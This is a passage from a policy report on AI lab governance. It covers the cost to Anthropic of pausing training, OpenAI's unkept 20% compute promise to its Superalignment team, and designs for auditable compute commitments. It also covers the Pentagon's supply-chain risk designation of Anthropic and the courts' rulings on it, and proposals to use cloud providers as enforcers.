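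If a training run needs a fifth of Anthropic's compute, a share invented for this example, six weeks of that capacity would cost about $1.6 billion. If the company delays the run for six weeks and uses the capacity for other work worth 90% as much as starting on time, the delay wastes about $160 million. If the other work is worth only half as much, because the cluster suits large training runs and little else, the waste is about $800 million, or about a tenth of the company's full compute bill for the period.

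The next model would also go on sale later. If that model raised revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would cost about $780 million at the third-quarter rate. The loss could be larger, because customers who moved to a competitor in the meantime might not come back. Anthropic would lose this revenue even if it owned all its chips and owed its suppliers nothing.

Pausing the launch of a finished model is riskier. The lab can still earn money by using its chips to serve existing models, but it has already paid for a product it isn't selling, and competitors may release something better in the meantime. Halting all sales is far more expensive. Over six weeks, Anthropic would lose about $7.8 billion in revenue at the third-quarter rate and still owe its suppliers.

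The company could afford one six-week pause in sales. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, not counting money from the share sale, and six weeks of compute payments would use about 6% of that. If it continued to sell nothing, the scheduled compute payments alone would exhaust these reserves in about a year and a half, and wages would shorten that.

A halt in sales could also delay financing from Google, which depends partly on revenue over the previous 12 months. Anthropic can still request up to $20 billion, according to the October filing, rather than the $30 billion reported in April. According to Zinner, Google can defer the money tied to revenue targets, but Anthropic says it has historically exceeded those targets. Anthropic has so much cash that it could probably wait. A smaller lab that needed its supplier's next payment to cover wages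 would have much less freedom to stop selling a model.

### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has also made commitments with a face value of about $730 billion, by one count. Anthropic's total is higher, at $900.9 billion, but it also includes leases of buildings and power that run as late as 2045, so comparing the totals does not show which company has bought more compute. The market research firm IDC (2026) judged in May 2026 that Anthropic had less committed capacity than OpenAI. Anthropic has since raised the maximum value of its SpaceX contract from about $45 billion to $120.5 billion, so it may now have more.

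OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $5.8 billion every six weeks. Anthropic's $8.2 billion figure is for a later year, when OpenAI will probably spend more too. If OpenAI delayed one training run, it could use most of the chips for something else.

A long slowdown could be harder to negotiate for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Oracle and Microsoft account for about three-quarters of OpenAI's commitments, so OpenAI would need a large concession from at least one of them. Oracle can hardly afford to give one because so much of its business depends on OpenAI. Anthropic's largest minimum commitment, to Google, is only about 13% of its total, so it would need smaller concessions from more suppliers. It could also end its contract with SpaceX without asking for a concession.

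The total face value of OpenAI's contracts doesn't show how much it would still owe if it used less computing power. If some of the contracts allow it to postpone deliveries or sublet chips, a slowdown could cost much less than that total.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and usually most expensive stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment, roughly how reliably it behaves as intended. He said no security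 incident had caused the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would wait longer if necessary.

The compute contracts did not prevent this decision, even though Anthropic had just told investors that it owed $900.9 billion. Its new shareholders do not seem to have minded, since Parekh cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly because Amodei had also proposed new laws and other safety measures that day.

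It is less clear what Anthropic did with the compute. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would now spend the time and chips on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another pointed out that Amodei had also described moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. Both could be true. If the chips went to later training stages, the delay may have cost the company very little and barely slowed it down.

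Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the group's model, the six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the forecasters think is slightly too low. Much of the difference is presumably because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, so the company can begin the run in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

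Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later models. The same forecasters estimate that keeping this rule while AI speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. All these estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that restricting how a lab uses a finished model can slow the lab down more than delaying one training run. The waiting period would also leave few chips idle, because the new model could still do other work.

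Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He was describing Anthropic's position in the race, which it could lose even if the delay barely changed when dangerous AI arrives. The risk of falling behind probably mattered more to Anthropic than paying for idle chips.

Anthropic's chief executive announced and defended the decision, so it does not test whether a board can force a lab to slow down. If executives had opposed the delay, they could have cited the fixed compute payments as an argument against it. The calculations above suggest that this argument would have been weak against a six-week delay to one run, but much stronger against a long halt in sales.

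In the October filing, Anthropic was cautious about slowing down alone. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for others to do the same, but would take further steps to pace AI development only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic took two of those further steps alone, though both were small. Mowshowitz also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed in using AI to improve its own AI.

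Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a general pause for different reasons, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that it can be built safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Compute payments are not among his reasons, though the head of a newly listed company would be unlikely to tell investors that it couldn't afford to stop.

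## Who inside a lab can decide what its computing power is used for?

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive chose to postpone a training run. If he had opposed the delay, it would have required someone else in the company with the power to stop the run or give its chips to other work. Charters and trust agreements mostly deal with who appoints the directors, whose general authority over the business includes compute. In practice, executives divide the compute, and directors may hear about it much later.

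| Lab | Who appoints the directors | Who can stop a training run | Who can change the compute budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes all of them | The chief executive or the board; the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release | Executives, under the board |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; the founders' special share normally decides the rest | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, or the board | Executives, under the board |
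| Google DeepMind | Shareholders of Google's parent, Alphabet, where two founders hold about half the votes | DeepMind's leaders or Google's | Google's executives |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Zuckerberg and his executives | Zuckerberg and his executives |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX's shareholders; Elon Musk holds most of the votes | Musk and his executives | Musk and his executives |

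The last two columns are partly inference, since none of these labs appears to have published a rule on who divides its compute.

### OpenAI's Foundation

The broadest power in the table is the Foundation's ability to dismiss the whole board of OpenAI's business. To use that power to change what the chips are used for, the Foundation would have to replace enough directors, and the new directors would have to order the chief executive to make the change and perhaps dismiss him if he refused. OpenAI's earlier board dismissed the chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days.

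The conditions California set in 2025 offer a quicker route, because they let the Foundation's safety committee require changes to safety procedures, as Stokel-Walker notes, as well as halt a release. By the time a model is ready for release, the lab has already used the compute to train it, and its own researchers may have been using the model for weeks. The committee could argue that a dangerous training run is a matter of safety procedure, but executives could answer that the agreement lets the committee halt releases and leaves training to them.

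A similar dispute could arise over the compute budget, because the mission-only rule for OpenAI's directors covers safety and security but not other business. Suppose executives move 30,000 chips from safety research to a video product. The directors could count the expected profit in the move's favour if it is ordinary commercial planning, but not if it is a safety decision. The committee could try to settle the matter in advance by making the safety research budget part of OpenAI's safety procedures.

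Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they oversee. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026 and attends the business's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Observers can't stop a training run, but they can learn about one before it starts, which would help with the lack of information that Aghion and Tirole blame for boards losing control.

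The agreement with the states may also change. Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that OpenAI will ask the attorneys general to modify it if the structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price.

### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

The Trust chooses four of the seven directors on Anthropic's board, but *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that one of those four seats carries additional approval requirements. If someone outside the Trust must give that approval, the trustees can freely choose only three directors, which is less than a majority.

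Vacancies can have the same effect. Jay Kreps, a director elected by the Trust, resigned in May 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the forum user loops (2026), points out that the Trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. If the investors' director had sided with the two founders on the board, Amodei could have won a vote on a training run even if every director chosen by the Trust had opposed him.

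The trustees have little say over compute. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article that the Swiss magazine Bilanz published shortly before Anthropic's IPO filing, described a trust that could block important decisions. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the filing states that the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions can be right if the Trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects or through a few specific approval rights.

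Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains one such right. Normally the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. But if they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other companies are creating anyway, Sharma reports, the board and the Trust must both approve the assessment. This gives each a veto over an excuse that a lab in a race is especially likely to use. However, the executives write the assessment and could avoid the veto by basing their case on something else.

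The Trust also receives advance notice of certain actions. According to loops, under the charter that applied before the listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Notice before a very large training run would be just as useful, because the trustees could then ask their directors to object while the chips were still free for other work.

It is less certain that the trustees would know what to ask. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees in October as a global health executive, a national security expert, a former head of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds could probably judge whether executives were being honest about a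 delay, but they would need help to judge whether a particular run needed to be delayed.

### When the founders and employees can overrule the Trust

Critics doubted the Trust's independence long before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, on terms Anthropic had not published. In June 2026, Fortune was still reporting that a supermajority of investors could terminate it.

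Under the October filing, the founders jointly hold 50.1% of the general vote through a single Class F share. Other employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz describes the founders as needing the employees to overrule the Trust, so the founders' share is probably not enough on its own.

If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their share, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the public shareholders, Lichtenberg explains. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust's position should become stronger as founders leave. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms after the founders' share ends, which would make it harder to replace the whole board quickly.

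These votes weaken the claim that scarce compute protects a board from its staff. In 2023 OpenAI's employees had no vote, so they threatened to leave for Microsoft. If the Trust's directors blocked a training run at Anthropic, employees who opposed them could instead support the founders in a vote, without needing chips anywhere else. The Trust could therefore be overruled even if a severe compute shortage kept every researcher at Anthropic.

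Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E shares if they join a rival, which gives them a reason to stay. In Hirschman's terms, Anthropic has given its staff more voice and attached a penalty to exit. The penalty is probably trivial compared with the value of their ordinary shares, since Class E shares pay nothing.

If the founders and trustees agreed to ignore the Trust's own rules, few outsiders could object in court. Sharma reports that to sue, a shareholder or group must have held at least 10% of a defined pool of voting shares for a year, and must keep that stake throughout the case. The pool excludes the founders' special share. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected before the listing, such a stake would cost roughly $100 billion, excluding the non-voting shares held by Google, Amazon and a charitable fund. The trustees, the company and the founders' group can also enforce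 the agreement, but in this case they would be the ones breaking it.

### Labs inside companies that own the chips

Google, Meta and SpaceX own much of the compute their labs use, so outside cloud providers have much less power over those labs. The parent companies can also use the chips in another part of the business during a delay. But none of the three labs has a separate foundation or trust that can appoint its directors, and the parent can usually change a safety policy as easily as it adopted one. A researcher at one of these labs who objected to the compute budget would have to persuade the people who set it.

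Owning compute gives a lab's commitments little protection, as the history of SpaceX's lab shows. The lab began as xAI, a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024, shortly before it opened its own large data centre in Memphis. xAI dropped the commitment even as it became less dependent on cloud providers, because the people in control no longer wanted it.

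DeepMind's founders wanted a separate body, and before selling their company to Google in 2014 they obtained a promise of an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that an agreement signed around the time of the sale would put any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built under the board's control. The names of the board's members remained secret.

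According to a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report, DeepMind's leaders negotiated with Google for years over a more independent legal structure. One idea was a structure that nonprofit groups use, because the founders thought no single company should control such powerful technology. DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks. The Journal explained that DeepMind's independence made little financial sense for Alphabet, given how much it had invested in DeepMind and was still willing to spend.

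DeepMind depended on Google's compute. In late 2017 it used 5,000 of Google's TPUs to generate practice games for AlphaZero, a system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Google did not rent TPUs to outside customers until a few months later, so DeepMind could not have obtained them from anyone else at the time. It could have used Nvidia's chips, but it would have had to rewrite its software and find someone to pay for the chips.

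Money was probably a greater obstacle to DeepMind's independence than chips. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. Chips were easier to rent in 2021 than during the 2023 shortage, so a backer willing to cover DeepMind's losses could probably also have paid for a large cluster.

Google owned all of DeepMind's shares, so the founders could get a new structure only if Google agreed or if they left and started again. Their dependence on Google's chips and money weakened their threat to leave, but Google could have refused their request even if chips had been plentiful.

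If Google had agreed to make DeepMind independent, the lab would probably have continued to run on Google's TPUs. It would have had a board responsible for upholding its mission and a single supplier of computing power with a large financial interest in its work, much as OpenAI did with Microsoft. In 2023 Google instead merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that the combined team would be "backed by the computational resources of Google".

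### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known public promise about how a lab would divide its compute. It created a team called Superalignment, under Sutskever and Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", and added later in the announcement that this would be over the next four years.

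The wording is ambiguous. "Secured" could refer to chips already running or to machines Microsoft had agreed to build. "Over the next four years" could mean a fifth of those chips for the whole period, or a single total spread over that period. Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's compute show how much these readings differ. The table uses the estimate for the end of 2023, which is probably higher than the true figure for July.

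| What the promise could mean | H100-equivalents due at the end of 2025 | Share of OpenAI's compute at that time |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the chips running in 2023, for four years | About 21,000 | 1.2% |
| A fifth of one year's compute at the 2023 level, spread over four years | About 5,000 | 0.3% |
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has at the time | About 349,000 | 20% |

The last reading is more generous than the words support, but an outsider who remembered only "20% for safety" might well have understood it that way.

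Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team's compute had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. The report cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who disagreed or were unsure about how the 20% was supposed to work. Their accounts are anonymous but fit Leike's public complaint that month. Nobody has published usage figures showing how much compute the team received.

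Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Members of the US Senate then asked whether the company would still keep its promise. In August, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI maintained that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, rather than one team's budget. Under that definition, compute spent on testing a new product for harmful answers might count, even if long-term research on controlling superhuman AI received none.

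Nobody could enforce the promise. OpenAI made it in an announcement and, as far as is publicly known, not in any contract with the team. Leike and Sutskever worked for the executives who turned down their requests. Sutskever was also a director when OpenAI made the promise, but he lost his seat after Altman's return in November 2023. The new directors could have demanded usage figures, though there is no public sign that they did. The only threat the team's leaders had left was to resign, and resigning did not get the team the chips.

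The chip shortage also made the promise expensive. Renting 21,000 H100s for a year would have cost about $550 million at $3 an hour per chip, which was close to the middle of the market range in early 2023. OpenAI was turning users away at the time for lack of capacity, so each chip given to the team could have meant fewer customers. Scarcity makes executives much less willing to give up the chips that dissatisfied researchers want, even though it may keep those researchers at the lab.

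### What an enforceable promise would need

Most of the parts already exist in some form at one lab or another. Suppose a lab has 100,000 H100-equivalents for research and training and promises 10% of them to safety research.

The promise first has to hold when the lab's total compute changes. A percentage provides less compute when a supplier delivers too little, and a fixed amount becomes trivial as the lab grows, as happened under the first reading of OpenAI's promise. The lab could therefore promise 10% of its research compute or 10,000 H100-equivalents, whichever is larger. Safety research would then get 30,000 if research compute grew to 300,000, and would still get 10,000 if it fell to 60,000.

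The definition of the promised computing power should cover quality as well as quantity. Otherwise, executives could meet the target with old chips, or with time that a product team can interrupt. An experiment that needs 2,000 connected chips for a week can't run on chips that become unavailable every few hours. The promise could require the same priority and the same mix of chips that the lab's main research teams receive.

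Usage records are the easiest part, because a shared cluster needs software to decide whose job runs next, and this software can record which team used which chips and for how long. The lab would mainly need to label each job by purpose and stop anyone from changing the labels later. It should also record refused requests. Otherwise, no one could tell from the records whether a safety team with low usage had few ideas or executives had refused its requests.

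Someone who doesn't depend on the chief executive then has to read the records. OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's Trust could appoint an auditor to do this. The promise should give the auditor the right to talk to researchers and report directly to the body that made the appointment. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 in a dispute about communications with an outside evaluator, which shows why staff would want written permission to talk to the auditor.

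The reader's report needs to have consequences, and the most practical is to let a committee withhold approval for the next large training run. Such runs are few and executives plan them months ahead, so the committee would make perhaps a handful of decisions a year. The lab would need approval to start any run above a certain size, and would get it only if the reader confirmed that safety research had received its share in the previous quarter. This follows Aghion and Tirole's advice for a superior who knows less than the subordinate, since the directors would only have to check a number rather than judge the run itself.

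The usual legal remedy for a broken promise is damages, which achieve little when a company would be paying one of its own teams. Making up the shortfall in chips would work better. If safety research received 7,000 H100-equivalents in a quarter when it was owed 10,000, it could get 13,000 in the next, before any large run began. Sharma proposes that anyone who overrides a safeguard at a lab should first have to record their name and reasons. The same rule could apply here, with the record going to the committee.

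Sharma also recommends that, before approving a launch, boards ask the finance chief to model the cost of a 90-day delay, including the computing bills that would continue. A committee that had seen this calculation would find it easier to refuse approval, because it would know whether the lab could afford to wait.

### Secrecy, speed and loopholes

Someone could read the records of a lab's training runs under a confidentiality agreement, as financial auditors already do with equally sensitive documents. The records should stay confidential because they could reveal to competitors what the lab was building. The public could get a single percentage once a year. Anthropic's annual public benefit report would be a natural place for it, since the 2026 edition ends with a commentary by the Trust (Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026)). But a percentage is easier to manipulate than detailed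 records, so its value would depend almost entirely on trust in whoever had read the records.

Speed is a more serious objection. Frontier labs are often only months apart, and a committee of part-time directors might take weeks to meet. The lab could prepare the figures while it planned the run and give the committee five working days to answer. It would also need a rule for what happens if the committee doesn't answer. If silence counts as approval, executives could avoid review by sending the request just before a holiday. Treating silence as refusal would prevent this, but a merely disorganised committee could then leave thousands of chips idle. A mission constraint should probably still treat silence as refusal, with a deputy who can act when the directors are unavailable.

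Loopholes are the hardest problem. Executives could split one large run into several smaller ones, so the limit should apply to all the compute that goes into a model, not to each run. They could also move work to a partner's data centre, so the records have to cover every supplier.

Checking whether work is labeled correctly is harder. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful to customers, so a lab could count all of that work as safety research. The reader could count only the work that the lab would not have done anyway for commercial reasons. This test requires judgment, and the lab's researchers will often know the answer better than the reader. A narrow definition of safety research would be easier to check but would leave out some valuable work.

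Reserving compute for a safety team could waste some of it, since a team of 20 people may not be able to use 10,000 chips well. Estimates of how far researchers and compute can replace each other are too uncertain to determine the best share to reserve. A lab could instead promise the team the right to use the chips when it needs them and let other teams use the rest. Executives could still defeat that right by refusing to let the team hire, so any assessment of the promise should also consider staff numbers.

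### Which safeguards would survive a threat to leave

The table gives a judgment for a lab that rents its compute and whose staff or supplier strongly opposes the safeguard. The judgment assumes that the staff could find other jobs or the supplier other customers.

| Safeguard | If staff threaten to leave | If a supplier threatens to leave |
|---|---|---|
| A defined share for safety research | Probably survives if the share is small | Survives; the supplier receives the same payment |
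| Usage records | Survive | Survive |
| An independent reader | Survives unless senior executives join the threat | Survives, if the supplier's own secrets stay protected |
| Approval for large runs | Could fail if a whole team has a backer | Could fail if the supplier earns money from the next model |
| Repayment in chips | Likely to survive if automatic, but executives will ask for exceptions | Survives, unless it delays a run the supplier wants |
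| Dismissing executives who break the rule | Could fail, as in 2023 | Depends on whether the supplier would rather work with them |

Reserving a small share of the chips for safety research carries little risk of driving researchers away. In the earlier exit model, a researcher valued staying at 70 and leaving at 60, given an 80% chance of getting compute elsewhere. If losing 10% of the chips to safety research lowered the value of staying to 67, the researcher would still stay. If the committee blocked the researcher's main project for a year and the value fell to 50, the researcher would do better to leave. The committee's power to block projects makes the promise enforceable, but it is also the power most likely to provoke departures.

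A threat by safety researchers to leave would often give executives a reason to keep a promise of compute. What happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team suggests that this threat is weak on its own. Leike's departure damaged the company's reputation but left its products and most of its staff in place. His team would have had more influence if someone independent had reported, while he and Sutskever still worked there, that the team had not received the compute it was promised.

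Suppliers have little reason to care which of a lab's teams uses the chips. Hold-up, where a supplier exploits the lab's dependence on it to demand concessions, is a risk only when a safeguard reduces or delays the supplier's earnings, for example when the supplier sells the lab's models to its own customers. The lab could reduce that risk by disclosing its approval rule before signing a contract, so that the supplier can't treat a refusal as a broken promise.

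A lab inside Google, Meta or SpaceX could adopt every one of these safeguards without fearing an outside supplier, but its parent could quickly cancel them all. The OpenAI Foundation could order the business to keep a promise about compute and replace the directors if they refused. Anthropic's Trust would have to work through the directors it elects, and the founders and employees could still overrule it. For an internal budget rule, who can repeal it probably matters more than whether the lab owns its chips.

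## Can a government use a lab's suppliers to enforce or override the lab's own rules?

A lab's executives can cancel its internal rules but not a law, so a government could enforce a rule that the lab's board had failed to enforce. It could also force the lab to drop a rule that everyone inside wanted to keep. Either way, it might act through the companies that supply the lab's compute. In February 2026 the US government issued an order that, taken literally, would have acted on Anthropic through its compute suppliers.

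### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the dispute over those terms led to two lawsuits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives one of the fullest public accounts of the dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit, because it couldn't see how the military used Claude and couldn't change or switch off a model after delivering it.

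In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it didn't, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon or the Pentagon's affiliates. He also warned that he might make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to serve national defence.

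The two threats contradict each other, as the court observed, because the first is based on Anthropic being a danger to national security and the second on its being essential. The government is not known to have used the act. In principle, the act could also have affected Anthropic's access to chips, since it allows the government to put its orders ahead of other customers'. A cloud provider that received such an order might have to take capacity away from a lab. There is no public sign that anyone proposed this.

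Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first American company to receive that label, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

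### How the order could have reached Anthropic's chips

Cloud providers sell compute to Anthropic and sell Claude to their own customers. Laws on supply-chain risk protect buyers from dangerous products, so they apply to the sales of Claude. These laws can stop a provider from putting Claude into a system it builds for the military.

Hegseth's post also covered the first kind. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supplied Anthropic, and in 2022 the Pentagon had awarded cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total to them and Oracle. If "any commercial activity" included renting out chips, the three companies would have had to choose between Anthropic and the military.

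| Order | What it covered | Could it cut off compute? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Federal agencies' use of Anthropic's products | No | A California court has blocked it |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | All business between Anthropic and military contractors | Yes, as written | The same court found it unlawful |
| Designation under section 3252, a 2010 law | Anthropic's products in national security systems | No | The same court set it aside |
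| Designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security | Claude in the Pentagon's systems, including contractors' work on them | No | An appeals court upheld it; Anthropic wants a rehearing |

In court, the government described its powers much more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an update from the law firm Wiley, the Justice Department told the judge that under section 3252 contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. It said they could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

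The government also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all business with Anthropic, but it would not agree to an injunction against the ban. The judge, Rita Lin, noted that the Pentagon could enforce the ban quietly by declining to give new contracts to companies that ignored it. A supplier therefore has to guess what officials will do, regardless of the law. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the orders, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

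### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin suspended the orders before her on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 is about an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and she saw no reason to think Anthropic would. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Even after the designation, its negotiator had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

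The 2018 law is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review decisions made under it. That court refused in April to suspend the designation, and on 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse military work. The majority also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of Anthropic's views on regulation.

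Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. If the ruling stands, a lab that hopes to sell to the military has a reason to remove its limits before negotiations start.

The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November.

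### What the suppliers did

In early March, Microsoft, Google and Amazon each said their customers could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon. None of them is publicly known to have withheld compute. Google and Amazon made large investments in Anthropic in April, while the designation under the 2018 law was in force. SpaceX, another large military contractor, was renting data centres to Anthropic by June.

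So Anthropic kept both limits and, as far as outsiders can tell, all of its compute. It lost its Pentagon business, which included an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. It told the court that the orders could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they all took full effect. The company could afford that, with revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone.

Hegseth's ban is only a weak test of whether suppliers would protect a lab. It was in force for 27 days and had no legal basis, so a supplier's lawyers could reasonably have advised waiting. Nobody knows what Amazon or Google would have done if Congress had authorised the ban.

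The financial interests of Google, Amazon and Microsoft have since shifted in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic now owes them at least $276 billion over the life of its contracts, about thirty times the maximum value of the Pentagon's 2022 cloud contracts. But the Pentagon buys much more than cloud services from these companies, and an administration can also hurt them through merger reviews, tariffs or export licences.

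The Pentagon could get what it wanted from another lab without breaking Anthropic's rule. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the deal included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed in a memo to staff as "safety theater". A lab can keep its limit and still have little effect on what the government does with AI if a competitor accepts looser terms.

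### The June order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was an "is-informed letter", a notice to one company that it needs a licence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It also applied inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for all customers, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports.

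The government did not publish the letter. Export controls usually restrict transfers of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply them to people who merely use a model. In June the Commerce Department allowed release to a few trusted partners. It ended the directive on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

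The department sent this order directly to Anthropic, which switched off its own models. Anthropic presumably kept its chips and could use them for older models. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI, yet they required nothing from Amazon or Google. A government can stop a release without involving suppliers when the lab obeys the law, but it might need them if the lab refused or secretly carried on.

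### Cloud providers as inspectors

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud providers to enforce rules on AI labs. It compares the providers to banks, which must check who their customers are, record transactions and refuse some of them. Providers would secure AI systems, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers do and act against those who break the rules.

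- *Security*: protecting models and data from theft.
- *Record keeping*: storing information about who used how much compute.
- *Verification*: checking customers' identities and whether their activities match what they have reported.
- *Enforcement*: limiting or cutting off compute for customers who break the rules.

Providers could do much of this with information they already have. Suppose a customer rents 100,000 H100s for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. Each chip can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second at a precision commonly used for training, so the customer could do at most 100,000 × 10^15 × 2.6 million = 2.6 × 10^26 calculations. A run at 40% of that maximum would use about 10^26, the level at which President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 required labs to report a model to the government. The provider can work this out from its billing records, and it can probably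 also tell training from inference by how the chips behave.

A compute provider can't tell which data a customer used or whether a particular safety test took place, at least without seeing the customer's code and data. It could enforce a rule that no run above a certain size may start without approval, but not a rule that the safety tests must be finished first, unless someone else certified the tests.

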